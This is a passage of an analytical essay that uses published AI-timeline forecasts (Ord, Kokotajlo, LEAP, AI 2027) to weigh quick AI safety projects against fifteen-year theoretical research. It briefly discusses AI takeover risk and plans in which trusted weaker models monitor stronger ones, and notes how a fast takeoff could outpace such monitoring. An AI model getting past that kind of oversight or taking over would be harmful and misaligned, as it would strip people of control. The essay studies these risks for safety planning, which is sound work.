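| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

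During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, so later respondents had less to predict. Even so, the group foresaw a score of 40% a year ahead. Todd, writing eight months later with more evidence, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The survey respondents were worse at predicting AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

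A group of forecasters whose median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task is 2030 were about right on benchmarks, but forecasters with longer timelines did just as well, so the results don't favour either group's dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading of the first group's accuracy puts AI on track for 2030.

Past forecasts have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus prize tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If forecasters still overestimate growth in computing power, timelines based on their estimates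 will be too early.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. This gives little support to long timelines, because people with short timelines expected the same. Todd, for example, argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but also wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

Several dates given by company leaders have passed. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which had not happened by September. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled a 2023 interview in which Amodei expected something much like AGI in two to three years. That period ended in 2026, and Metaculus forecasters still don't expect the first general AI system until 2030. If leaders' five-year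 forecasts, like their six-month ones, take up to three times as long as predicted, a 2030 date given in early 2025 could become 2040. That would still not be late arrival, but nobody has tested whether the correction works over such long periods.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has superintelligence arriving in late 2027. According to Todd, the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has found that events are moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 27 to 34 months. Revenue is ahead of the scenario. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company in the same month. AI's speedup of software research is further behind the scenario than most of the other measures.

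The scenario's superintelligence would arrive after 2045 only if progress from 2025 onwards averaged less than 13% of the scenario's pace. That would require a severe slowdown or a halt, far more than the modest delay seen so far. However, the comparison covers only the early part of the scenario. Sceptics such as Erdil mainly doubt the later part, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster.

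### Which forecasts get scored

Reviews of past forecasts tend to find more large underestimates of AI than large overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often. When AI solves a problem in 2026 that researchers expected to remain unsolved until 2054, reviewers can immediately see the full 28-year error. If researchers expect AI to solve a problem in 2027 and it takes until 2055, a reviewer in 2026 finds no error, and a reviewer in 2030 finds one of only three years. Such overestimates do occur. In 2023, according to Asterisk, AI still could not match people at folding laundry or playing Angry Birds, years after the 2016 survey had asked about both.

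A survey with 39 tasks will also include a few very bad forecasts by chance, and those are the ones that people remember.

Forecasters can be scored only on questions with clear answers, which favours the kind of work AI learns fastest. Companies can train models on problems that a computer can check, and Epoch AI points out that many optimise theirs for SWE-bench Verified. It also warns that RE-Bench's tidy problems, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, are quite unlike research on millions of lines of real code. Messier work produces fewer scorable questions. Some questions also become impossible to score. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

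### How far the late tail should move

Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster gave a 40% probability to transformative AI arriving after 2045, and AI then beat most benchmark forecasts by a wide margin. The forecaster should compare how likely such a surprise was if transformative AI arrives by 2045 with how likely it was if transformative AI arrives later.

If benchmarks are a good guide to transformative AI, the two probabilities might be 60% and 20%. The revised probability of late arrival is then

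0.40 × 0.20 ÷ (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 = 18%

If benchmarks are a poor guide, AI could beat the forecasts almost as easily in a world where transformation takes decades. With probabilities of 50% and 40%, the result is

0.40 × 0.40 ÷ (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.16 ÷ 0.46 = 35%

A forecaster who finds the two cases equally plausible can average the likelihoods, to 55% and 30%, which gives 27%.

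Revenue is the best evidence for a strong link between test scores and useful work, because customers pay for useful work and their spending also exceeded forecasts. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the 4% that most of the LEAP panel had expected.

A study of ordinary work suggests the link may be weaker. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based tasks from their own occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. This means the odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.6 in 15 months. On FrontierMath, the odds roughly doubled during 2025 and then rose more than twentyfold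 by September 2026, though the data on ordinary work end before that jump. The average for ordinary work also rises more slowly because it covers many jobs, and AI is unlikely to improve at all of them at once. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030, so even this slower measure doesn't suggest a wait of several decades.

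In forecasts based on growth in computing power, much of the probability of late arrival depends on that growth slowing from about 2029 onwards. Events in 2025 and 2026 could therefore look the same whether transformative AI arrives in 2032 or the slowdown delays it past 2045, which also weakens the link between how forecasts have fared so far and when transformative AI will arrive.

The same is true of worlds where a moratorium or a war causes the delay. Suppose such interruptions make up 10 of the forecaster's 40 percentage points. Fast benchmark progress is then as likely in those cases as in the early ones, and even with a strong link the late tail falls only to 25%:

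(0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 25%

Forecasters can also overreact by counting one surprise several times. The results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the METR time horizon and the Millennium problem probably all stem mostly from the faster progress that began in 2024. Treating them as four independent surprises, each only weakly linked to when transformative AI arrives, would reduce the probability of a late arrival from 40% to 21%, almost as much as a single strongly linked surprise would.

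With these corrections, someone who gave late arrival a 40% chance in early 2025 should probably lower that to between 25% and 35%. People who forecast in 2026 should adjust less, because they had already seen much of this evidence. LEAP's panellists gave their dates for AGI in April and May, after the surprises on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the main new evidence for them is the mathematics.

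## The expected value of research that takes years to pay off

Slow research can be useful even if transformative AI doesn't arrive late. A theory that is ready at the end of 2041 could help with any arrival after that date, including one in 2043. The value of the research therefore depends on the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by the time the research pays off. For a fifteen-year programme begun now, that probability is somewhat larger than the probability that transformative AI arrives only after several decades.

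A simple formula for the expected value of a piece of research is

expected value = *p* × *S*(*L*) × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that the research succeeds, *L* is its payoff lag, *S*(*L*) is the survival probability at the end of that lag, and *V* is the good the finished work does if it is ready in time.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord makes this calculation for a book that would take about five years to pay off. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no risk of being too late. After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

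Deciding whether to write the book requires comparing its chance of being in time with that of the alternatives, which may also come too late. On Ord's forecast, a two-year project has a 95% chance of being in time, and the book has a 79% chance. The book's greater risk of being late therefore lowers its value by about 17% relative to that project (0.79 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.83).

### A fifteen-year theory against two-year work

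The researcher from the opening example can build a monitor by the end of 2028 or develop a theory by the end of 2041. Suppose at first that both projects cost the same and are equally likely to succeed. The theory is the better choice if its value once completed is more than *S*(2) ÷ *S*(15) times the monitor's, where *S*(2) and *S*(15) are the two survival probabilities.

Ord's survival probabilities come from the bell curve fitted earlier to the logarithm of his waiting time. His median is 12 years from 2026 and the upper end of his 80% interval is 100 years away, so the width of the curve's upper half is

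ln(100 ÷ 12) ÷ 1.28 = 1.65

because the 90% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. The end of 2041 is 16 years from the start of 2026, which puts it ln(16 ÷ 12) ÷ 1.65 = 0.17 standard deviations above the median. The chance of arrival after that is 43%, or 44% once the small chance of arrival during 2026 is ruled out.

Kokotajlo now expects AI sooner than the 2030 median that Ord reported. One reader interpreted a chart in the AI Futures Project's spring update as showing 50% by July 2029. In August, a comment under Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the median less than two and a half years away. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), by late November Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than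 any human expert before 2029. The calculation below uses a median of the end of 2028 for him and keeps the tail of his earlier forecast, with about 10% after 2050.

The third curve uses the LEAP experts' answers to the Forecasting Research Institute in spring, including their 20% chance of no agreement this century.

| Forecast | Milestone | Survival to end of 2028 | Survival to end of 2041 | Value the theory needs, as a multiple of the monitor's |
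|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 91% | 44% | 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 99% | 74% | 1.3 |

Part of the gap between the rows comes from their different milestones rather than from disagreement about dates. The LEAP multiple is probably too low for this purpose, because AI could become able to take over before most of a panel agrees to call it AGI. Kokotajlo's multiple is probably somewhat too high, because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development.

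With the figures published in spring 2026 and a start at that time, fifteen-year survival was 45% for Ord, 18% for Kokotajlo and 76% for LEAP, and the multiples were 2.1, 4.2 and 1.3. Kokotajlo now expects AI sooner, but his multiple has fallen to 3.3 because the shorter timeline reduced the theory's chance of being in time by about a sixth and the monitor's by about a third, from 74% to 50%. Very short timelines make a strong case for work usable within months, but a weaker case for two-year projects than many people assume.

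Erdil's forecast has moved earlier too. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 and that his median for full automation is now 2040. This puts a little under half of his probability for full automation after 2041. On this forecast, a theory that takes fifteen years to develop would need to be worth about twice as much as two-year work to have the same expected value. That multiple is close to the one from Ord's forecast.

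Someone unsure which forecast to trust should average the survival probabilities before dividing. With equal weights, the three forecasts average 80% for 2028 and 44% for 2041, which gives a multiple of 1.8. Averaging the three multiples instead gives almost 2.3. That is too high because both projects are likely to fail if Kokotajlo is right, so those scenarios should count for less in the choice between them.

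The chance of success can matter more than any of this. If the monitor has a 60% chance of working and the theory a 10% chance, the multiple on Ord's forecast becomes

(0.60 × 0.91) ÷ (0.10 × 0.44) ≈ 12.5

Halving the theory's chance of success would double the multiple to 25. Moving from the LEAP forecast to Kokotajlo's raises the multiple by a factor of 2.5. Two colleagues who disagree about whether a research programme can work may therefore differ as much over its value as two with very different timelines.

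### Changing the assumptions

The basic calculation assumes that the theory is useless for exactly fifteen years and fully useful afterwards, and that the monitor remains useful however late transformative AI arrives. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each number is again how many times as valuable the theory must be.

| Change | Ord | Kokotajlo | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
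| The theory takes either 8 or 22 years, with equal chances | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| A fifth of the theory's value comes after five years | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Both projects do good every year, for up to ten years or until arrival | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| The theory takes 25 years | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| The monitor is obsolete ten years after it is ready | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| The alternative is seven two-year projects in a row, and the theory must beat their total | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

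Uncertainty about the payoff lag slightly raises the theory's survival probability. On Ord's forecast, that probability is 44% if the lag is 15 years and 61% if it is 8. If the lag is 22 years, the probability falls only to 35%, because the hazard rate is lower in later years. If lags of 8 and 22 years are equally likely, the average survival probability is 48%, compared with 44% for a certain lag of 15 years.

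This assumes that the speed of the theory is independent of the speed of AI. If hard problems slow both down, their speeds will tend to be correlated. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, AI arrives sooner, and the theory takes ten years and has a 20% chance of being ready before transformative AI. In the second, AI arrives later, and the theory takes twenty years and has a 60% chance. The overall chance is 40%. Now suppose instead that the theory is equally likely to take ten or twenty years in either world. If a twenty-year theory has a 10% chance in the first world and a ten-year theory has an 80% chance in the second, the overall chance is 42.5%. The correlation therefore removes some of the benefit of uncertainty, but only 2.5 percentage points in this example.

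Partial results help more. A programme to explain how an AI system's goals change might produce a useful test for changed goals after five years, long before the full theory is finished. If that test provides a fifth of the total value, the required multiple under Kokotajlo's forecast falls from 3.3 to 2.7, because the test has a 32% chance of being ready in time, compared with 15% for the finished theory.

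Some research does good every year it is in use. A monitor can prevent accidents with ordinary AI agents, and a theory can give other researchers something to build on. For such work, the expected number of years in use before transformative AI arrives is a better measure than the chance of being ready in time. On Ord's forecast, that number is 6.7 of the first ten years for the monitor and 3.7 for the theory, a multiple of 1.8. The calculation needs a limit on useful life, because otherwise most of the total would come from distant centuries in which transformative AI still hasn't arrived. For work whose only purpose is to make transformative AI itself safe, the chance of being ready in time remains the right measure.

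Value can also grow after a project is finished. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a large part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. An organisation or research field that grows by 20% a year gains expected value in any year when the hazard rate is below about 17%, since 1.20 × 0.83 is about 1.

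The same comparison shows when to spend longer on a project. Delaying the monitor from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 lowers its expected value by about 6% on Ord's forecast and 17% on Kokotajlo's, so the delay is worthwhile only if it makes the monitor at least 6% better on the first forecast or 20% better on the second. An extra year on the theory in 2042 lowers its expected value by only 3% or 5%. But a theory that takes 25 years instead of 15 loses about a quarter of its expected value on Ord's forecast and over a third on Kokotajlo's.

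The results change most when we assume the monitor goes out of date. If it helps only when transformative AI arrives between 2029 and 2038, it has a 42% chance of mattering on Ord's forecast. The theory has a 44% chance, so it needs no extra value to match the monitor. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the kind of neural network they run on, so a late arrival may well involve systems unlike today's. But the row overstates the theory's advantage, because people who build a better monitor in 2036 will probably learn something from the one built in 2028. The theory may also rest on assumptions that don't hold for later systems.

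The last row is about how to count the researcher's time. One person who spends fifteen years on the theory could instead finish seven two-year projects, the last at the end of 2040. Like the theory, the later projects might come too late. On Ord's forecast, the theory must be worth about ten times as much as one project, or 1.5 times as much as all seven together. The higher multiple of 2.1 applies to a funder who could spend the same money on more people now and have all their work finished by the end of 2028.

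These figures don't account for the possibility that AI systems will finish the theory early, which would shorten its payoff lag. They also assume that a successful project is equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* estimates that work against AI takeover probably does the most good if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years. Accounting for this would raise the multiples.

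### How long research takes to reach use

Fifteen years is a plausible payoff lag for basic research, though studies of science measure it in different ways. Edwin Mansfield's *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991) used information from 76 large American companies about products and processes introduced between 1975 and 1985. The average time from the end of the academic research to the first commercial use was about seven years, not counting the years spent on the research itself. Mansfield also counted only research from the fifteen years before each innovation, so the average excludes longer lags.

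James Adams found a longer lag in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), which compared the growth of scientific literature with the productivity of American industries. Academic research took roughly 20 years to show up in productivity. This effect comes later than first use because a new method can affect an industry's productivity only after many companies have adopted it.

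In medicine, people often quote an average of 17 years from research to practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 studies in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (2011) and found that few could be compared, because they measured the lag between different events. An average lag is also a poor guide to any single project, and these averages leave out research that never found a use, which the formula should account for in *p*.

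If fifteen years covers only developing the theory, and putting it into use takes another seven, the research takes 22 years to pay off. The required multiples then rise to 2.6 for Ord, 4.6 for Kokotajlo and 1.6 for LEAP. Seven years is probably too long for software, because an AI company can change how it trains a model without building a factory or waiting for a clinical trial.

The path of one alignment method from research into products is well documented. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A model learned to predict their choices, and the system then trained on those predictions instead of on a hand-written score. OpenAI adapted the method to language models and in January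 2022 made models trained with it the default for its paying developers. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method.

The first major use therefore came four and a half years after publication, and the public saw it after almost five and a half. This was a favourable case because the method worked in small experiments from the beginning, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to develop it, since it made language models more pleasant and useful to customers. A theory that has no working example and earns no money will probably take longer. Since even this success took about five years, "near-term" should refer only to work that developers could begin using almost at once.

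### How often a slow project remains the best choice

Ord considers someone whose best option, if there were no danger of AI arriving first, would take five to ten years to pay off. He guesses that about half the time, it would still be their best option after accounting for timelines. He argues that it is not unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than their second best.

On his forecast, the risk of finishing too late explains little of that 50% failure rate. Work that begins at the end of 2026 has a 75% chance of being in time if it takes five years and a 54% chance if it takes ten. To match the expected value of two-year work, these projects need to be only 1.2 and 1.7 times as valuable when they finish in time, so a project that is several times as valuable would easily exceed either threshold.

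The rest of the reduction must come mainly from Ord's other point, that safety and governance work is more neglected now than it will be later. If that doubles the value of direct work done now, the slow option must be 2.4 to 3.4 times as good as the fast one. For someone whose best option is usually two to four times better than the next, the slow option could plausibly have an even chance of meeting that threshold. On Kokotajlo's forecast, with the same doubling, the threshold rises to between 3.1 and 4.9, and many fewer slow options would meet it.

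Ord gives no data on how far people's best options exceed their second best, and people may misjudge this most for slow projects. Someone who picks the most promising of many options tends to pick one whose value they have overestimated. The designer of a monitor can find out within months that it works poorly, but a theory may go years without a clear test, so the overestimate lasts longer. If a researcher thinks the theory is worth three times as much as the monitor but has overestimated the theory's value by a factor of two, the true multiple is 1.5, which is too low to justify choosing the theory under Ord's forecast.

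In other cases timelines matter less than Ord's estimate suggests, because the second-best option may also be slow. A professor choosing between two ten-year research programmes faces the same survival probability for both, so that probability doesn't affect which is better. It matters only if a faster alternative is nearly as good.

### Wentworth's argument that the date hardly matters

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against choosing projects by timeline. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), he estimates that the best alignment idea available at any time would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy. If AI is further away than that, whether ten years or a hundred, he thinks researchers should look for better ideas and improve their basic understanding. He puts the threshold for recruiting and training people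 at about five years.

The history of learning from human preferences fits Wentworth's estimate for implementation quite well. OpenAI showed in September 2020 that the method could make a large language model write better summaries, and was using it in a commercial product 16 months later. Researchers spent the earlier years studying how to apply the method, which Wentworth would count as part of the search for better ideas.

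Wentworth wrote in 2022 that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Some forecasters are no longer so confident. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and even Ord's forecast implies about a 6% chance of transformative AI by the middle of 2028. Under Wentworth's rule, someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast should now put much of their effort into deploying the best methods available.

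His claim about longer periods depends on how research produces value. Suppose one programme produces one unit of useful understanding each year for fifteen years, and another produces all 25 of its units at the end of the fifteenth year. On Ord's forecast, the first has an expected value of about 10 units and the second 10.9. On Kokotajlo's, the first is worth about 5 units and the second 3.7. Which programme is better depends on the timeline, even though both are long-term research.

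A commenter called sudo raised this kind of case under the post, citing work on defining agency as research that is unlikely to pay off without a large investment of time. Wentworth agreed that being wrong on this point would change his conclusion. He expects the progress that matters to come from solving problems that block many approaches at once. Each solution opens up several new strategies, so it should bring useful results along the way. His own work on abstraction began with questions about agent foundations, and he thinks it could also help researchers interpret neural networks. He doubts that research is on the right path if it doesn't address any such shared problem.

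This is good advice for choosing among theoretical projects, since a programme with useful intermediate results loses less value if transformative AI arrives early. But the arrival date still matters unless most of the value comes early. When a fifth of the theory's value comes after five years, the required multiple still ranges from 1.3 to 2.7 across the three forecasts. Wentworth's example also shows only that foundational work may be relevant to more practical research, not that it has led to a method companies have adopted.

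When sudo asked what would follow if deployment took five years, Wentworth answered that he would care about the chance of takeoff within about five years, a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, and still hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100. By the same reasoning, the threshold is fifteen years for a theory that takes fifteen years to develop and is useless until complete. He is right that such a theory would be ready in time whether AI came in 30 years or 100, but it would have no value if AI came in 10.

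*Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that it matters little whether AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and 80% by 2050, or 15% and 50%, because either forecast is enough to make alignment a priority. But a plan that matures in 2050 has a 20% chance of being in time on the first forecast and 50% on the second, so it is worth two and a half times as much on the second. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* accepts that timelines could affect which alignment research is useful and whether plans that take decades deserve serious thought.

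Another objection, from Daniel Paleka's comment on Wentworth's post, is that dangerous AI will probably resemble current models if it comes within ten years, but methods for interpreting transformers might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth replied that researchers should then study the likely design directly, because the design determines the date and not the other way round. Adam Jermyn answered that the date can matter by itself. For example, if the world lost the ability to make chips, AI would take longer to arrive, and researchers would have more time to invent designs that need less computing power.

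Jermyn's example applies to several of the causes of late arrival. A war over Taiwan or a long moratorium could delay transformative AI without providing any evidence about its eventual design, but each extra year would give researchers more time to replace today's methods. Someone who expects such a delay has reason to prefer theory that doesn't depend on transformers, even if they don't know what will replace them.

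## Whether safety work achieves more if AI arrives early or late

The comparison between the monitor and the theory assumed that finished work does the same amount of good whenever transformative AI arrives. But one more safety researcher might make a real difference in 2028, when the field is small, and little difference in 2050, when tens of thousands of people may be working on the problem. Or the researcher might achieve more by 2050, after twenty more years of learning what the problem is.

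The leverage of a scenario is the expected good that a unit of effort would do if AI arrived on that scenario's date. A researcher or funder decides where to direct the next unit of effort by multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage. A scenario with a 20% probability deserves the effort more than one with a 60% probability if the effort would do more than three times as much good in it.

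### Reasons to focus on early arrival

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, and some of the most useful projects may not have been done. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of total effort does the same amount of good. The good done by an extra year of work is then inversely proportional to the total work done before AI arrives. If that total grows by 21% a year, it is 17 times as large in 2045 as in 2030, so an extra year of work does a seventeenth as much good if AI arrives in 2045 as it would if AI arrived in 2030. With growth of 10% a year, it does about a quarter as much. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, thinks that how neglected safety work is can affect the value of direct work more than the risk of finishing too late does.

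Takeover may also be more likely if AI arrives early. Forethought expects early arrival to bring a faster takeoff, meaning that capabilities grow faster once AI can do AI research by itself. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones and help with alignment research. If capabilities jump within months, the trusted models may fall too far behind to do this.

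Safety work that cuts the odds of takeover by a given proportion lowers the probability most when the risk is near 50%. Cutting the odds by a tenth lowers a 50% risk by 2.6 percentage points, a 10% risk by 0.9 and a 90% risk by 1.0. Someone who thinks takeover is almost certain if AI arrives by 2028 should therefore expect safety work to achieve no more in that scenario than in a fairly safe one.

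Safety researchers also have unusually good access to the companies that lead AI development today. Many work at or with these companies, so a new method has a fair chance of reaching the systems that matter. They would probably lose much of this influence if a government took over development or if Chinese companies moved ahead. Early arrival also makes it more likely that transformative AI will resemble current models, which researchers can use to test their ideas. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, although he still wants a balance between early and late scenarios.

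The familiar technology may also reduce the risk of AI takeover if AI arrives soon. Current models learn from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of human values, which Forethought thinks makes it easier to train them to behave well. A future system that learned entirely by winning strategy games might have no such understanding. Forethought still thinks takeover risk is probably higher overall if AI arrives soon.

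### Reasons to focus on late arrival

People preparing for a late arrival have longer to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of AI safety's funding and staff, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Growth at that rate would multiply the community's resources by 6 to 55 over the 18 years from 2027 to 2045. The community could instead shrink or abandon its original aims. Ord adds that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, the public may have stopped listening to people who warned about it.

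Growth helps the field, but it makes each later member less important. Governments and other philanthropists will probably also spend more on safety, and they may solve problems that today's researchers expect to solve themselves. Someone who wants to benefit from the compounding therefore has to start early and cause some of the growth.

Better understanding could matter more than additional money. Researchers have analysed some threats in depth only in the past few years, including the possibility that a small group uses AI to seize a country. With another decade or two, they might find much better ways to prevent this. Cybersecurity, mathematics and philosophy would also advance in that time, and safety researchers could draw on that progress.

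Takeoff is likely to be slower if AI arrives late, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improvements work fastest and will probably be the first that AI automates, whereas a late takeoff is more likely to depend on building factories. Second, every improvement in AI may be hard to make, which would delay both transformative AI and the progress after it.

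A slower takeoff would give governments more warning, and would give both governments and safety funders more time to use AI systems that are still under control. Hiring a thousand good researchers takes years, but once one AI system can do a research job well, a funder can pay for a thousand copies of it. By 2045, governments and companies would also have had many years to get used to AI, but those years would bring more opportunities for war, engineered pandemics and AI-generated propaganda.

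Some actions have very different effects depending on when AI arrives. Forethought considers outreach to school pupils and support for candidates in junior political offices much more useful if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. The White House realised that the restrictions might encourage China to build its own chip industry, but it was mainly thinking about shorter timelines. By 2035, China will have had 13 years to build one. The restrictions could therefore help if AI arrives in 2028 but do harm if it arrives later.

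### How neglected safety work is

The AI safety field is small but growing fast. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, February 2026) puts the number of people working on the most important AI challenges at a few thousand.

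These figures can't give a reliable growth rate because they cover different groups. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts staff at safety organisations and misses many academics. It estimates growth of about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff, but the 30% figure comes from a straight-line fit. If the field keeps adding the same number of people each year, its percentage growth will fall.

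More recent evidence suggests faster growth. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found no reliable headcount for 2026, but projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety research fellowships this year, about twice the number counted in the whole field in 2025. MATS, a well-known fellowship, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though the share may be lower for other programmes. Safety papers also rose from 0.3% of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

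If this growth continues, safety will be much less neglected in 2045 than it is now, which supports the case for prioritising early scenarios. But the field mainly lacks experienced people. Many of the new fellows need supervision, and organisations struggle to find senior researchers and research managers to provide it. METR has only 35 staff and has trouble hiring even with salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it can raise the money to expand but can't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). An experienced researcher may therefore achieve far more in an early scenario than a student who would spend most of the remaining time in training.

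Even if early scenarios are neglected, near-term work may not be the most neglected kind of research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 620 people in technical safety, of whom eight work at the three active organisations devoted to agent foundations. The list leaves out people who work independently or at universities, but agent foundations would be a small part of the field even if the true number were five times as large. Some researchers avoid it because they doubt that it will produce anything useful, so its small size doesn't show that one more person would achieve much there.

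### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In January 2026, Forethought compared three scenarios, in which AI R&D automation arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates AI R&D first, and rapid software improvements follow in a world much like the present one. The safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but has little time to spend the money well. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of overtaking it. AI at least as good as today's has had a decade to spread through the economy, possibly with a slump in investment. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, takeoff is probably slower still, and people may be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers during takeoff.

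Forethought separates two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make AI takeover less likely, and the other is to make the future better if takeover doesn't happen:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = increase in its value without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

In the first formula, leverage depends on more than the size of the risk, because preventing takeover does less good if a small group would then seize power anyway.

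In the note, two researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of a future without takeover. They assumed that nearly all of the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and multiplied the probabilities of four conditions for reaching one. Each percentage in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. A score of 1 would mean that all four were certain to hold.

| Condition | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
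|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control almost all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No war, pandemic or similar catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and different groups can strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
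| **Value of the future without takeover** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Mia's four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. That makes the future about 75% more valuable in her 2035 scenario than in her 2045 one, instead of the 93% Forethought reports.

Both researchers give the highest value to 2035 because the danger of concentrated power changes over time. Mia thinks a fast takeoff in 2027 would probably leave the United States dominant, with a 22% chance that a small group then takes control of it. By 2045 she puts that chance at 7%, but the chance that China becomes dominant rises from 10% to 50%. She gives Chinese dominance about a 50% chance of leading to extreme concentration of power. By her estimates, the overall chance of extreme concentration through American dominance therefore falls from about 19% to 2%, while the chance through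 Chinese dominance rises from 5% to 25%. Both researchers also expect Chinese dominance to make good values and open debate less likely, although Will sees some chance that state control of information would protect people from manipulation by AI.

Will's totals are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he thinks few people have values good enough to lead to a near-best future. This doesn't affect which scenario to focus on, since that depends only on the ratios between the totals for different dates. On Mia's numbers, someone should focus on 2027 instead of 2035 if they could reduce takeover risk at least 29% more in the earlier scenario. On Will's numbers, they would have to reduce it at least 54% more.

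Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, so it advises them to focus on shorter timelines. It advises funders to focus on scenarios where AI arrives closer to 2035, because new projects can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. For people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover, it tentatively recommends scenarios around 2045. It expects takeover to be less likely by then, but can't tell whether these people could achieve more, since they might understand the problems better but have less influence over AI developers.

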